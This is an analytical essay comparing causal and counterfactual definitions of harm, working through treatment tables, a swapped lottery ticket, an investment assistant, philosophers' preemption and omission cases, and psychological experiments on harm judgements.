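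The table gives the expected harm of each option under each possible default action. The last column gives the causal figures if Treatment 2 doesn't stop the disease in allergic patients.

| Option | Default: no treatment | Default: Treatment 1 | Default: Treatment 2 | Causal definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Treatment 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.20 |

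### Comparing each patient with the best alternative

Richens and colleagues object that the causal definition requires measuring harm against the best possible treatment for each patient. Medical researchers usually compare how often something bad happens to treated patients with how often it happens in a control group, not in a group where every patient got the drug that suited them best. If Treatment 1 works less well than Treatment 2 for some people, doctors usually say it benefits those people less, not that it harms them. Richens and colleagues accept that comparing with the best treatment may suit a doctor who can tell which patients are resistant or allergic.

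Switching all 100 patients from Treatment 1 to Treatment 2 would save 16 of them and kill 16 others, though no doctor in the story can see this. It is therefore odd to count the 16 who would have been saved as victims of the decision not to switch.

Beckers and colleagues reply that comparing each treatment only with doing nothing ignores a real alternative. They also point out that under this default, a hospital that treats nobody causes no harm. Not treating would then be preferable to Treatment 2, which goes against medical practice.

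This follows only if the hospital cares about nothing but harm. Richens and colleagues maximise expected utility minus $\lambda$ times expected harm, and call $\lambda$ *harm aversion*. Treatment 2 scores $0.8-0.1\lambda$ and no treatment scores 0.5, so the hospital would choose Treatment 2 unless $\lambda$ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues try values of 10 and 100 when calculating doses of the antipsychotic aripiprazole, and say that a fairly large value is appropriate there. If Treatment 2 were the only drug available, a hospital with a harm aversion of 10 would withhold it, and 50 patients in every 100 would die instead of 20.

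In the aripiprazole example, caution requires giving up much less benefit. The dose with the greatest expected effect is 19.3 mg a day, and a harm aversion of 100 lowers the recommended dose to 17.3 mg. Richens and colleagues report that a somewhat lower dose can cut the expected harm by 90% while reducing the treatment effect by only 2%. These figures depend on the assumption that a patient's random variation carries over from one dose to another, which no trial can check directly.

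There is also a more general problem with comparing an act with the best alternative in every state. Suppose that the default utility is at least as high as the best available outcome and that contingencies make no difference. The causal harm in each state is then the utility of the best available outcome minus the utility of the actual one. Decision theorists call this quantity *regret*. Its average is

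$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{a'} U(Y_{a'})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[U(Y_a)\big]$$

The first term is the same for every act, so the act with the least expected harm is always the one with the greatest expected utility. Neither group makes this point about the causal definition. The but-for comparison therefore had to give the two treatments the same figure, because they have the same survival rate. Under a high default, expected harm can rank acts differently from expected utility only if contingencies matter.

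A lower default can also separate them, as in the case of the patient whom medication keeps stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery would cure the patient completely, with utility 1, but has a small probability $p$ of killing them. With a default of 1, Beckers and colleagues give the expected harm as 0.5 for medication and $p$ for surgery. With nothing held fixed, their formula gives $0.5(1-p)$ and $0.5p$, because medication does no harm to a patient whom surgery would have killed, and a patient who dies in surgery would otherwise have had only 0.5. Their conclusion still holds, since surgery does less expected harm whenever $p$ is below a half.

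Once the default falls to 0.5, the expected harm of medication is 0 and that of surgery is $0.5p$, so medication does less harm however small $p$ is. Beckers and colleagues present this as an advantage, because people shouldn't have to risk a terrible outcome when a good enough one is guaranteed. But someone who only minimised harm would keep the patient half well for life to avoid a one-in-a-million risk.

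### A death under the recommended treatment

In the table, every option has an expected harm of 0 when it is the default. Beckers and colleagues base an objection on this in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*. A doctor prescribes a drug, and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient. But the most obvious default is to prescribe the drug, and with that default there is no harm under the counterfactual definition.

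Suppose the patient would have had a utility of 0.9 if the illness had gone untreated, and has a utility of 0 after the reaction. Under the causal definition with a default utility of 1, the harm is $0.9-0=0.9$. Under the counterfactual definition, the harm is 0.9 if the default is no treatment and 0 if the default is the prescription.

Richens and colleagues reply that they claim only that no act is harmful compared with itself, not that default actions are harmless. Someone who asks whether the drug harmed the patient is comparing it with no drug. In the version Richens and colleagues give, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives Treatment 2 to an allergic patient, who dies. We can't tell from this alone whether the patient was robust, so the harm compared with no treatment is 0.5. Compared with Treatment 1, it would be 0.8.

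The reply works for someone asking after a death whether the drug was harmful, but less well for someone who has to build a default into a policy. In an appendix, Richens and colleagues sketch a learning system that chooses treatments for depression and uses the standard treatment rules as its default. Such a system can't count deaths caused by the standard treatment as harms, however many there are.

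If Treatment 1 is standard, Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.16, so any harm-averse system keeps Treatment 1. The same reasoning keeps Treatment 2 if that is the standard. In that case, the system continues to use a treatment that kills some robust patients who would have recovered without it, because it counts the 16 patients in 100 who would lose from the change and gives no extra weight to the 16 who would gain. A default of no treatment avoids this and favours Treatment 1, but it may also lead a cautious hospital to withhold a drug that saves lives.

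### A swapped lottery ticket

A lottery example, which neither group discusses, makes the effect of worst-case comparisons easier to see. A client holds one of 100 tickets, exactly one of which will win. Before the draw, an adviser swaps it for another. Winning has utility 1 and losing has utility 0. Assume for now that the swap does not affect which ticket wins.

Under the counterfactual definition, keeping the old ticket is the natural default. The swap does harm only if the old ticket wins, so the expected harm is 0.01. The expected benefit is also 0.01, so the two cancel.

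Under the causal definition, the adviser could have picked any of the 100 tickets. The new ticket loses in 99 draws out of 100, and in each of those draws another choice would have won. With a default utility of 1, the swap is a but-for cause of the client's losing rather than winning, so the expected harm is 0.99. Every other choice, including keeping the old ticket, also has an expected harm of 0.99. With a default of 0, the swap never does harm, even if the old ticket wins.

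Neither figure matches what people would say about the adviser. If both tickets lose, the client has nothing to complain about, and if the old ticket wins, the client has lost a fortune because of the swap. There are several ways to get close to 0.01 under the causal definition, but each has a drawback:

- The modeller can list only the two tickets involved. But the adviser really could have chosen any of them, and Beckers and colleagues count it as a merit of their approach that it considers all the alternatives.
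- The default utility can be 0.01, which is what a ticket is worth before the draw. The expected harm is then $0.99 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0099$. But this assigns a harm of 0.01 to every losing draw, including the one in which the client gave away the winning ticket.
- The default can be the utility that the old ticket would have brought. That gives exactly 0.01, but a default that always follows the default action turns the causal definition into the counterfactual one.

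Another repair, which neither group proposes, is to choose one contrast before averaging instead of a new one in each state. This means calculating the expected harm of the swap relative to each of the other tickets and taking the largest result. Each ticket wins one draw in 100, so with a default utility of 1 the answer is 0.01. The procedure still gives 16% for Treatment 1, whose worst contrast is Treatment 2, and 20% for Treatment 2, whose worst contrast is no treatment with the disease held harmless. It removes the benefit of hindsight and still allows contingencies, but the uncertainty about how Treatment 2 affects allergic patients remains.

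So far, the swap hasn't affected which ticket wins. But suppose a machine draws the winner by blowing numbered balls around, and the swap delays the draw by a second. Without the swap, the balls would have fallen differently, and there may be no fact about whether the old ticket would have won, only a 1 in 100 chance that it would have.

The counterfactual definition can represent this with its probability $p(y^*)$. Every client whose new ticket loses now suffers a harm of 0.01, and none suffers a harm of 1. The expected harm is $0.99 \cdot 0.01 = 0.0099$, almost the same as before. But it is doubtful whether losing in this way is even a small harm, rather than an ordinary result of exchanging one fair chance for another.

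The causal definition requires a background state that determines the outcome of every possible choice, so the modeller has to imagine a separate draw for each ticket. If these draws are independent, the probability that at least one of the other 99 choices would have won is $1-0.99^{99}$, or about 0.63. With a default of 1, the expected harm of the swap falls from 0.99 to $0.99 \cdot 0.63$, or about 0.62. Nobody could test the independence assumption, because it concerns draws that never took place, but it reduces the expected harm by more than a third.

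### The investment assistant

Richens and colleagues use an investment example to distinguish harm aversion from risk aversion. Alice invests \$80 and expects a return that is normally distributed with a mean and standard deviation of \$100. Her automated assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that is certain to add \$10 to the return, or cancel the investment and give back her \$80. The default action is to leave the investment alone.

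An assistant that maximises the expected return multiplies the investment by 20. Whenever Alice would have lost money, this makes her loss 20 times as large, and the expected harm is about \$158. A risk-averse assistant, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the expected return, never makes the clever trade. If it is risk-averse enough, it cancels the investment, even though this lowers the expected return from \$100 to \$80. A harm-averse assistant makes the trade if its harm aversion is above about 12. The trade can't harm Alice compared with the default, since she gets \$10 more whatever the market does.

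The causal definition can give a different result for the trade, as in the following calculation, which is not in either group's papers. Suppose the default utility is the \$100 that Alice expects, and the market would have left her with a loss of \$100. The trade reduces the loss to \$90, but cancelling would have given her \$80. By the formula, the trade harmed her by $80-(-90)=170$ dollars, even though the market caused her loss and the assistant reduced it. To avoid this result, a modeller would have to lower the default utility when the market falls.

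### Small risks and many people

Averaging can also give answers that don't match how people choose. In another example from Beckers and colleagues, a manufacturer has to decide whether its driverless car should drive at the speed limit or at 80% of it. A trip at the limit has a one-in-a-million chance of killing the driver, and the slower speed halves that chance. Arriving quickly has utility 1, arriving a little later 0.9, and dying $-1{,}000{,}000$.

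With a default of 1, driving at the limit has an expected harm of about 0.5, from the one trip in two million on which the speed makes the difference between life and death. Driving slower has an expected harm of about 0.1, because the driver arrives a little late on nearly every trip. Minimising expected harm therefore favours the slower speed, but most people prefer the faster one even when they know the figures.

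Beckers and colleagues propose to replace each probability with a weighted one. If people treat one in two million as zero, the expected harm of driving at the limit drops to 0 and the faster car is preferred. In other situations, people give small probabilities too much weight, as when many Americans avoided flying after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The weighting describes behaviour well, but it isn't clear that a definition of harm should follow it, because a fatal crash is just as bad for the victim even if drivers tend to ignore the risk.

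Beckers and colleagues use the same idea on a puzzle from Alastair Norcross, who argues that people's judgements about harm can form a cycle. One premature death seems worse than five million headaches, and five million headaches seem worse than exposing five million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death. Yet that exposure seems worse than one death, because on average it kills five people. Beckers and colleagues answer that the risk is not the same in both comparisons. In one, people ignore the danger of driving to buy headache pills, while in the other they exaggerate the danger of a poisonous gas that threatens a city.

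Adding up harm over several people creates a further difficulty. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that could save five patients by killing Billy, a healthy passer-by, and taking his organs. They say that if the default is that everyone continues in their current state of health, killing Billy harms him and leaving him alone harms nobody. The second claim doesn't follow from their definition. If the hospital leaves Billy alone, the five patients die, which is worse than their default, and the operation would have saved them, so leaving him alone is a but-for cause of five harms. If Billy's default utility is 1, each patient's is 0.5 and death has utility 0, leaving Billy alone does a total harm of 2.5, compared with 1 for killing him.

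Getting the intended verdict requires lowering the patients' default to the level of dying, as with the thirty bystanders in the waiting room. Another proposal is to add a penalty when a policy harms a small group much more than everyone else, which could protect Billy if the penalty is large enough. Under the counterfactual definition with a default of no operation, leaving Billy alone does no harm, while killing him produces a benefit of 5 and a harm of 1, so the hospital spares him only if its harm aversion is above 4.

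### Whether unobservable outcomes should guide treatment

All the figures for the two treatments came from a model that stipulated how each patient would respond to every option. A real trial can't provide that information. It can show that 80% of patients survive with a treatment and 50% without, but these results are compatible with any expected harm from 0 to 20%, for either treatment. Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the true model is unknown. This is cautious, but it assigns an expected harm of 20% to both treatments and so removes the difference between them that the example was meant to show.

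The causal figures have the same problem, because Beckers and colleagues get 16% by assuming that the effects of the treatments are independent. If the 20 patients who die under Treatment 1 were exactly the 20 who are allergic to Treatment 2, they would die under either treatment, so giving one rather than the other would not be a but-for cause of any death.

Researchers in precision medicine, which tries to fit treatments to individual patients, have been arguing about whether such unobservable facts should affect treatment at all. In the 2026 revision of *Quantifying Harm*, Beckers and colleagues summarise the dispute. The statisticians Dawid and Senn defend the standard rule that doctors should treat if and only if treatment raises average survival. Mueller and Pearl, who work on causal inference, reply that doctors should also consider how many patients the treatment would kill who would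 otherwise have recovered. They read "first, do no harm" as giving those patients more weight. Dawid and Senn take them to be proposing the rule

$$\text{treat if and only if } P(\text{benefit}) > (1+\lambda)\,P(\text{harm})$$

With $\lambda=0$ this is the standard rule. Otherwise $\lambda$ is the harm aversion of Richens and colleagues, with no treatment as the default action. Beckers and colleagues conclude that their criticisms of the counterfactual definition also apply to Mueller and Pearl, and that the known limitations of maximising expected utility apply to the other side. They don't discuss how to learn the probabilities their own definition requires.

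Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, side with the standard rule and match it with a definition they call *interventionist harm*, which they contrast with *counterfactual harm*. A treatment does counterfactual harm if a patient fares worse with it than the same patient would have fared without it. It does interventionist harm if patients with the same known characteristics fare worse on average with it than without it. Of the two, experiments can measure only interventionist harm.

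Their main argument comes from medical ethics. A doctor who can't be certain of the outcome avoids wrongdoing by keeping to a standard of due care, and trials often show that two treatments both meet it. Even then, some patients who die under one treatment would have lived under the other. Treatments 1 and 2 save equally many people, but whichever one a doctor chooses, 16 patients in 100 die who would have lived with the other. If the doctor has nonetheless done no harm in the sense of the Hippocratic maxim, then harm in that sense can't be counterfactual harm.

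Sarvet and Stensrud also question why harm should weigh more than benefit. Withholding a drug from someone it would kill saves a life, and so does giving it to someone it would cure. Anyone who weighs the first more heavily has to think that killing a patient by treating them is worse than letting a patient die by not treating them. That may be right, but it is a moral premise that a causal model cannot establish.

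Mueller and Pearl hope to narrow the range of possible harm by combining trials with records of what patients choose. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the standard approach can use the same data. In an invented example, 80% of patients survive when a trial assigns them a drug. Outside the trial, half of patients choose the drug, and 90% of those survive. If the two populations are alike, 70% of the patients who decline the drug would have survived with it, since 90 and 70 average to 80. If 75% of them survive without it, they are right to decline. A doctor can learn this by asking patients what they want, without knowing how any individual would have fared under both options.

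The two treatments are a harder case for interventionist harm, which gives no reason to prefer Treatment 1 if only survival counts. But an autopsy can reveal whether a patient died of the disease or of an allergic reaction, so someone who thinks death from the reaction is worse can give it a lower utility without appealing to any unobservable outcome.

Richens and colleagues prove a theorem that seems to rule out this solution. Under mild conditions, any goal defined only by acts and observable outcomes will lead to needless harm in some changed environment. Harm is needless if another act would have had at least the same expected utility and less expected harm. The proof uses pairs of environments that give every act the same outcome probabilities and differ only in how much expected harm one act does. An agent that relies on outcomes alone will make the same choice in both environments,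 and that choice will be wrong in one of them.

But no experiment on those acts and outcomes could distinguish the two environments either. An agent that wants to avoid the harm has to get the equations from another source, such as knowledge of how the drug works in the body. The theorem therefore shows that harm aversion requires more than outcome data, but it doesn't settle whether doctors will usually have the extra information.

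Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, deny Mueller and Pearl's charge that they want to purge counterfactuals from medicine. They claim to derive a general result that the two kinds of analysis always agree about harm, so both camps will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings. The choice between the two treatments probably isn't such a setting, since a harm-averse doctor prefers one and a doctor who looks only at survival is indifferent.

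The newest criticism concerns choices among more than two treatments. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, describe a hypothetical group of tuberculosis patients and rank six outcomes from death (1) to a full cure without side effects (6):

| Option | Outcomes |
|---|---|
| No treatment | 1 for a sixth of patients, 4 for the rest |
| Strong antibiotics | 2 for half of patients, 5 for the other half |
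| Weak antibiotics | 3 for five sixths of patients, 6 for the rest |

At least half of patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. But at least two thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. A doctor who switches whenever a treatment benefits at least as many patients as it harms would go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, then back to no treatment. If the ranks are utilities, each option has an expected utility of 3.5, so a doctor who maximises expected utility has no reason to switch.

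Sawant and Stensrud list Richens and colleagues among those who use the definition they criticise. But the version they criticise counts how many patients are worse off and ignores by how much, while Richens and colleagues' Definition 3 weighs each loss by its size. With sizes included, expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility, which is zero for every pair of treatments here. A harm-averse doctor would therefore stay with whichever treatment came first. Even if the doctor takes the current treatment as the new default at each step, they switch only when the expected benefit exceeds the expected harm. Each switch then raises expected utility, so a series of switches can never lead back to the original treatment.

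## Whether the verdicts match considered judgement

When the two groups disagree about a case, they usually appeal to what people would say about it. Beckers and colleagues defend their definition by noting that it avoids the "counterintuitive conclusion" that Batman's heart attack did him no harm. Richens and colleagues reject the causal definition's verdict on the drowning soldier's officer because it seems wrong. But people's reactions can mislead, and both groups sometimes set them aside. Beckers and colleagues, for instance, say that anyone who finds the repaid theft harmful is thinking of blame. Defenders of the comparative account have used this kind of reply for longer, and some use it against the judgements about preemption that the causal definition was meant to capture.

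### Harm in one respect and harm overall

Hanna accepts that the heart attack did Batman no *overall* harm and tries to explain why this sounds wrong. Philosophers call harm in one respect *pro tanto* harm. Life-saving surgery, for example, does pro tanto harm because it is invasive, but it is beneficial overall. On Hanna's view, an event does pro tanto harm if it is bad for someone in itself, causes something bad for them, or prevents something good for them. It does overall harm if the bad it involves or causes, together with the good it prevents, outweighs the good it involves or causes and the bad it prevents.

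The heart attack hurt, so it did pro tanto harm. It also spared Batman the pain of the cannonball. If the pain of the heart attack was 3 on some scale and the cannonball's would have been 5, the heart attack was an overall benefit of 2. If the figures were reversed, it was an overall harm of 2. Neither calculation includes the years of life Batman lost, because he would have lost them anyway.

A painless heart attack would seem harmful too, so pain can't be the whole explanation. Hanna therefore adds a clause, drawn from Feit's principle of plural harm, that an event does pro tanto harm if it is one of a group of events that together deprive someone of something good. This clause also makes each of the two assassins' shots a pro tanto harm, although neither formal definition counts one shot alone as a harm. But it implies that the cannonball did pro tanto harm to a man who was already dead.

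Bradley grants that if Batman had known that either the heart attack or the cannonball would kill him, he probably wouldn't have cared which, and shouldn't have (leaving pain aside). So people may have two judgements about the heart attack: that it harmed him, and that it mattered much less than a heart attack that cost him decades of life. The counterfactual definition captures the first with a direct harm of 1 and the second with a total harm of 0. The causal definition gives a strict harm of 1 with or without the cannonball, so it captures only the first.

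Tanya de Villiers-Botha, in *Harm* (2018), suspects that the distinction between pro tanto and overall harm confuses harm with morally permissible harm. She says a surgeon does harm the patient by cutting, but the patient's consent or the greater harm averted justifies it. This fits the case of the marksman who shoots a captive to spare him torture, and it is close to what Beckers and colleagues say about that case. But it can't explain the reaction to the heart attack, which isn't anyone's act and so needs no justification.

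Feit defends the comparative account, yet Immerman quotes him calling its verdicts on cases like the heart attack "disastrous". Hanna thinks that people tend to moralise harm, which could account for some of the certainty that the killer with a backup harmed his victim. It doesn't account for the judgement that the heart attack was harmful, because no one did anything wrong. The heart attack is therefore better evidence about harm than the robberies and shootings are, even though those are easier to model.

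### What the coach could have done instead

Norcross's story of the choking coach is harder for the comparative account, because the coach himself would otherwise have done something worse. Bradley points out that if the choking was a benefit, then anyone can turn a painful attack into a benefit by becoming the kind of person who would have done something much worse instead.

David Boonin accepts that the coach did no harm, and compares him with a police officer who is about to write a \$25 parking ticket but instead takes four quarters from the unlocked car and puts them in the meter. Boonin says that taking the quarters didn't harm the driver if the officer was never going to leave the car alone. Feit is also willing to say that the choking itself did no harm, and likens it to torturing someone to prevent a third person from torturing them more severely.

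The philosophers Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg reply that these comparisons leave out an option, because what someone *would* have done can differ from what they *could* have done. We can stipulate that the coach could have walked away, even though he would have dismembered the philosopher if he hadn't choked him. It is then very implausible that the choking did no harm. Likewise, the officer could have left both the quarters and the ticket alone. He may have acted permissibly, but he still cost the driver a dollar.

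Feit tries to soften his verdict by saying that the choking belongs to a group of events that harmed the philosopher together. The others are the coach's feelings of rage. Johansson and Risberg answer with a dilemma:

- If the coach wouldn't have attacked at all without those feelings, then the feelings alone are the smallest group whose absence would have left the philosopher better off. The choking drops out as superfluous.
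- If he would have attacked anyway, out of some other hostility, then removing the choking and the first set of feelings may only lead to an equally bad attack. Adding the other hostile feelings to the group makes the choking superfluous again.

For free acts, Hanna gives up the plain comparative account. Hanna compares what happened with what would have happened if the coach had not freely performed *any act of that type*, not just the choking. The type depends on the most fundamental intention behind the act. The coach's was to hurt the philosopher, and choking and dismembering are two ways of doing so. Without that intention he would have left the philosopher in peace, so the choking did overall harm. But if the coach had no control over his rage and choking was the only way to keep from doing worse, Hanna thinks the choking was a benefit.

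Johansson and Risberg construct two cases against Hanna's revision of the comparative account. In one, the coach chokes the philosopher to discourage people from speaking in annoying voices. If he hadn't had that aim, he would have torn the philosopher's arms off to stop him from writing any more papers. His fundamental intention would then have been different, so on Hanna's account the choking did no harm. In the other case, the Joker shoots Batman to gain control of Gotham City. If he hadn't shot Batman, he would have tried to befriend him for the same purpose. If he hadn't wanted the city, he would have shot Batman anyway to keep up his reputation. Even the plain comparative account implies that the shot harmed Batman, but Hanna's revision implies that it didn't.

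Immerman avoids appealing to intentions by comparing the choking with doing nothing. If someone cheers up a sad friend with a few kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal that would have cheered her up more, the plain comparative account implies that the kind words harmed her. Immerman's comparison also avoids this false positive, because the kind words left her better off than doing nothing would have.

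Johansson and Risberg argue in *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* that this account faces fatal problems when an agent does several things at once. To use an example that isn't theirs, suppose a man hums while he stabs someone. If he had done nothing, the victim would have been fine, so the humming seems to leave the victim worse off than doing nothing would have. A causal model avoids this result by giving the humming and the stabbing separate variables. Setting the humming variable to "silent" leaves the stabbing unchanged, so the humming counts as harmless.

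The two formal definitions treat the coach as they treated the Joker who sprayed one of Batman's eyes instead of both. If the baseline is that the coach leaves the philosopher alone, they count the choking as a harm. The equations have no term for the coach's intentions, so the cases against Hanna don't change this verdict.

Johansson and Risberg also consider a simpler view, on which an act harms someone whenever *some* available alternative would have been better for them. This is condition H2 with an empty contingency. They reject it because almost everyone could, at any moment, benefit a huge number of people by giving away everything they own or becoming someone's servant for life. On this view, doing anything else would harm all those people. The threshold in H1 removes the objection only when the people who could be helped are already at or above the default utility. Strangers who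 could help a poor person and don't are in the same position as the thirty people in the waiting room.

The counterfactual definition assigns a total harm of 0 to the killer with a backup. Hanna's revised account and Immerman's account lend this verdict some support, since both distinguish the coach, who did harm, from the killer, who may not have. The distinction depends on whether the worse alternative was the agent's own doing or someone else's. The causal definition does not draw this distinction, which agrees with most people's first reaction to the killing but does not account for the second thoughts of those who defend the verdict of 0.

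### Gifts that almost arrived

The defenders also disagree among themselves about omissions. In *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012), Klocksiem argues that statements about what would have happened depend on context. His example is Archie, who buys a hat for Jughead and then keeps it. He says we assume that Archie was always going to keep the hat, so we don't think Jughead has lost anything. More generally, we tend to call an intervention a harm if it prevented a world that was better for someone and very similar to the actual one. If it would have taken an intervention to bring the better world about, we tend to see only a failure to benefit.

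Closeness to the actual world would explain many of the defaults in the earlier cases without an appeal to duty. Worlds in which the clerk hands over the clubs a customer has paid for, or a doctor follows the guidelines, are very close to the actual one. A world in which a passing bystander treats the patient is further away. But closeness gives odd results for people who regularly neglect their duties. If a doctor has ignored the guidelines for twenty years, the world in which he treats the next patient is remote, so his neglect counts only as a failure to benefit the patient, not as a harm. The same is true of a restaurant owner who always pockets the tips.

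Hanna replies that appealing to the closest world doesn't always avoid the verdict that the giver did harm, either. Suppose Archie keeps the hat only because a pretentious fashion critic mocks it and he worries that Jughead won't like it. He had quite firmly intended to give it away, so in the closest world where he doesn't change his mind, he may well hand it over. If he would, the comparative account implies that changing his mind harmed Jughead. Hanna accepts this, as he does in the case of Batman and the golf clubs.

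Hanna offers two responses to readers who find this hard to believe. They could require a harm to exceed some minimum size, or they could adopt a theory of well-being on which golf clubs make no difference to how well Robin's life goes. Neither response works if the gift is large enough. If Batman had kept a large sum of money instead, Hanna says, the harm would be large compared with the loss of some golf clubs, but it wouldn't follow that Batman had a strong moral reason to give Robin the money. Hanna treats the size of a harm and its moral importance as separate questions, and he doubts that all harms matter as much as philosophers often assume. Feit is less comfortable, and concedes that omissions remain "a strike" against the comparative account.

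De Villiers-Botha objects to another part of the defence, the claim that a mere failure to benefit isn't an event and so can't be a harm. She argues that this rewards thoughtlessness. In her example, Batman comes across Robin drowning, and it doesn't occur to him to help. On the no-event defence, Batman did not harm Robin, but a more considerate Batman who thought about helping and decided against it might have harmed him. Neither formal definition has this problem, because both treat not helping as a value of the act's variable, whether or not the agent thought about it.

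### Whether there is one notion to match

De Villiers-Botha traces the problems of omission and preemption to the comparative account's supposed neutrality between theories of well-being, which many philosophers like. She argues that this neutrality is an illusion, because people's judgements about harm already depend on what they think well-being consists in. Hanna's suggestion that one might choose a theory of well-being on which golf clubs don't matter lends her some support, since that theory would then decide whether Batman harmed Robin.

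Both formal definitions take the utilities as given. If having the clubs is worth nothing to Robin, then $U=0$ with or without them, and Robin is not harmed under either definition, whatever the defaults are. A modeller who gives the clubs a utility of 1 is therefore making an assumption on which the verdict depends. Some people who deny that Robin was harmed may be objecting to that utility rather than to the default, which was treated in earlier sections as the disputed part of the golf clubs case.

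Her later paper, *Harm as negative prudential value*, develops a non-comparative account, on which harm depends on what is bad for a person rather than on how they would otherwise have fared. Condition H1 is similar in one respect, because it requires an outcome below a certain level. But a winner who has half a jackpot stolen seems to be harmed while still doing well, so an account of this kind has to find something bad in the winner's situation other than a low level of wealth.

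Bradley makes the more drastic proposal that we drop the notion of harm altogether. He wants a definition that covers boulders as well as people, works with any theory of well-being, and explains why harm matters, and he finds that every proposed definition fails somewhere. Norcross thinks that people can go on using the word, but that whether an act harmed someone depends on which alternative is salient in the conversation, and that there are no deeper facts about it. *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard account against him and argues that in many cases there clearly are such facts.

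Richens and colleagues are closer to Norcross than they may appear, since they also let the question determine the comparison. A sceptic like Bradley could welcome their various figures as the better-behaved notions he asked for and still wonder why all of them should be called harm. Northcott is more optimistic in *Harm and Causation*. He also makes harm depend on a contrast, but he thinks this unites the word's several senses in one scheme.

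If Bradley is right, that would count more against Beckers and colleagues, because they claim that one definition, given a default, gets the cases right. In *A Simple Analysis of Harm*, Johansson and Risberg describe the two main contenders as the comparative account and the account on which harming is causing someone to be in a bad state, and they conclude that probably neither is true. Each formal definition is based on one of these accounts, with additions that answer some of the objections to it.

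### An objection from ordinary cases

In *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), Adam Wingårdh says that objections from special cases like these have limited force. He considers it a more decisive objection that, in most *standard* cases of harm, it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harm nor true that the victim would not have been.

The swapped lottery ticket that delays the draw gives an idea of how this could happen, and ordinary life could be similar. If a mugger hadn't broken someone's wrist, the victim would have walked home, perhaps safely and perhaps under a bus. (This illustration isn't Wingårdh's.)

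The counterfactual definition can absorb some of this. Suppose a broken wrist leaves the victim with a utility of 0.8. Without the mugging, there was a 0.999 chance of getting home unhurt, with utility 1, and a 0.001 chance of dying, with utility 0. The harm is then

$$0.999\cdot(1-0.8) + 0.001\cdot 0 = 0.1998$$

which is almost what one would get by ignoring the bus. This requires only that the victim would *probably* have been better off. Someone who thinks that harm requires more than a probability won't accept the repair. Nor will someone who thinks there is no definite probability either.

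Wingårdh's objection also applies to the causal definition. Although the definition isn't a counterfactual account in the usual sense, AC2 still requires that a better outcome would have followed under some contingency. A modeller who writes deterministic equations stipulates whether it would have, but if Wingårdh is right, there is often no fact about this.

His remark about special cases bears on the whole dispute, since the two groups argue almost entirely from such cases. Dismissing them would be hasty, though, because the untreated patient and the missed tumour are not unusual, and a definition meant for use in a hospital has to give some verdict on them.

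### Experiments on harm and morality

When philosophers call a verdict intuitive, they are mostly reporting their own reactions. Experiments can show how widely other people share those reactions, but many of them measure whether people think an act was wrong rather than whether they think it did harm.

An example is the preference for indirect over direct harm, which Richens and colleagues cite. The psychologists Edward Royzman and Jonathan Baron found in 2002 that people judge an act more moral if it causes harm as a by-product than if it does so directly. Pulling another person in front of an incoming bullet is direct harm, while jumping out of the way and exposing the person behind is indirect harm.

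*Perceived morality of direct versus indirect harm* reports two preregistered replications, with 46 students in Hong Kong and 314 Americans recruited online. Both found the preference for indirect harm, with effects of 0.46 and 0.47 standard deviations, compared with 0.70 in the original study. The intervals around the new estimates run from 0.26 to 0.65 and from 0.18 to 0.75, so the effect is probably real and moderate, though smaller than first estimated. The replications also confirmed several reasons for the preference, including intent, whether the agent acted or failed to act, and how likely the harm was.

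These results support the claim that people judge omissions and side effects more leniently. They don't show that people think such acts do *less harm*, since both options in each pair lead to harm and the participants rated how moral they were. Someone could agree with all of these ratings and still say that the officer on the riverbank harmed the soldier. (This sense of "direct" is also different from the one in the counterfactual definition, where it depends on which arrows are closed.)

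Other work suggests that moral and factual judgements are hard to separate even when researchers ask about harm. The psychologists Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray hold that people condemn an act as impure only if they perceive some harm in it, and supposedly harmless violations do seem to make people think of harm and suffering. If condemnation and perceived harm are this closely linked, participants asked whether Alice harmed Bob by a theft that Eve repaid may partly be reporting what they think of Alice. That makes the reply of Beckers and colleagues more plausible but doesn't establish it, because people may also condemn the theft for the harm they see in it.

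Kopec and Bruner's *No Harm Done?*, which concerns the nonidentity problem, comes closer to examining which notion of harm people use. Participants played a version of the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to share with another who has no say. Kopec and Bruner designed it to mimic choices that affect who comes into existence, and people behaved more selfishly when making such choices. Something like the comparative notion of harm seemed to influence the thinking of a substantial part of the public, and it had some effect on how much they gave. But participants were also substantially divided over which notion to apply.

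A game about sharing money differs from a policy about future generations, and even more from the case of a drowning soldier. The division still matters, because if people disagree about the notion of harm itself, no definition with a single verdict will match all of them, and a philosopher's finding a verdict obvious is weak evidence that most people do. The result mildly supports a definition that lets the questioner specify the comparison, but it doesn't show which default people would choose in any of the disputed cases.

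The usual distinction between doing harm and allowing it may also be too coarse. Barry, Lindauer and Øverland note in *Doing, Allowing, and Enabling Harm* that moral philosophers have mostly worked with these two categories, while psychologists who study causal judgement treat "enable" and "cause" as separate concepts. When Alice keeps her golf clubs and so leaves Bob open to a robbery, some people may want to say that she enabled or allowed the harm, not that she did it. Both formal definitions classify acts using a single notion of dependence. A participant who could answer only "harmed" or "didn't harm" might therefore reject the causal definition's verdict while agreeing with everything in the model.

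### What a direct test would have to separate

Neither group tested its verdicts on participants. The evidence so far moderately supports the view that the coach harmed the philosopher if he could have walked away, because even several defenders of the comparative account have revised it to get this result. It also supports saying that the heart attack harmed Batman in *some* sense. It doesn't settle whether the officer harmed the soldier, whether Alice harmed Bob by keeping her clubs or by a theft that Eve repaid, or whether an adviser who swaps one losing lottery ticket for another has harmed anyone.

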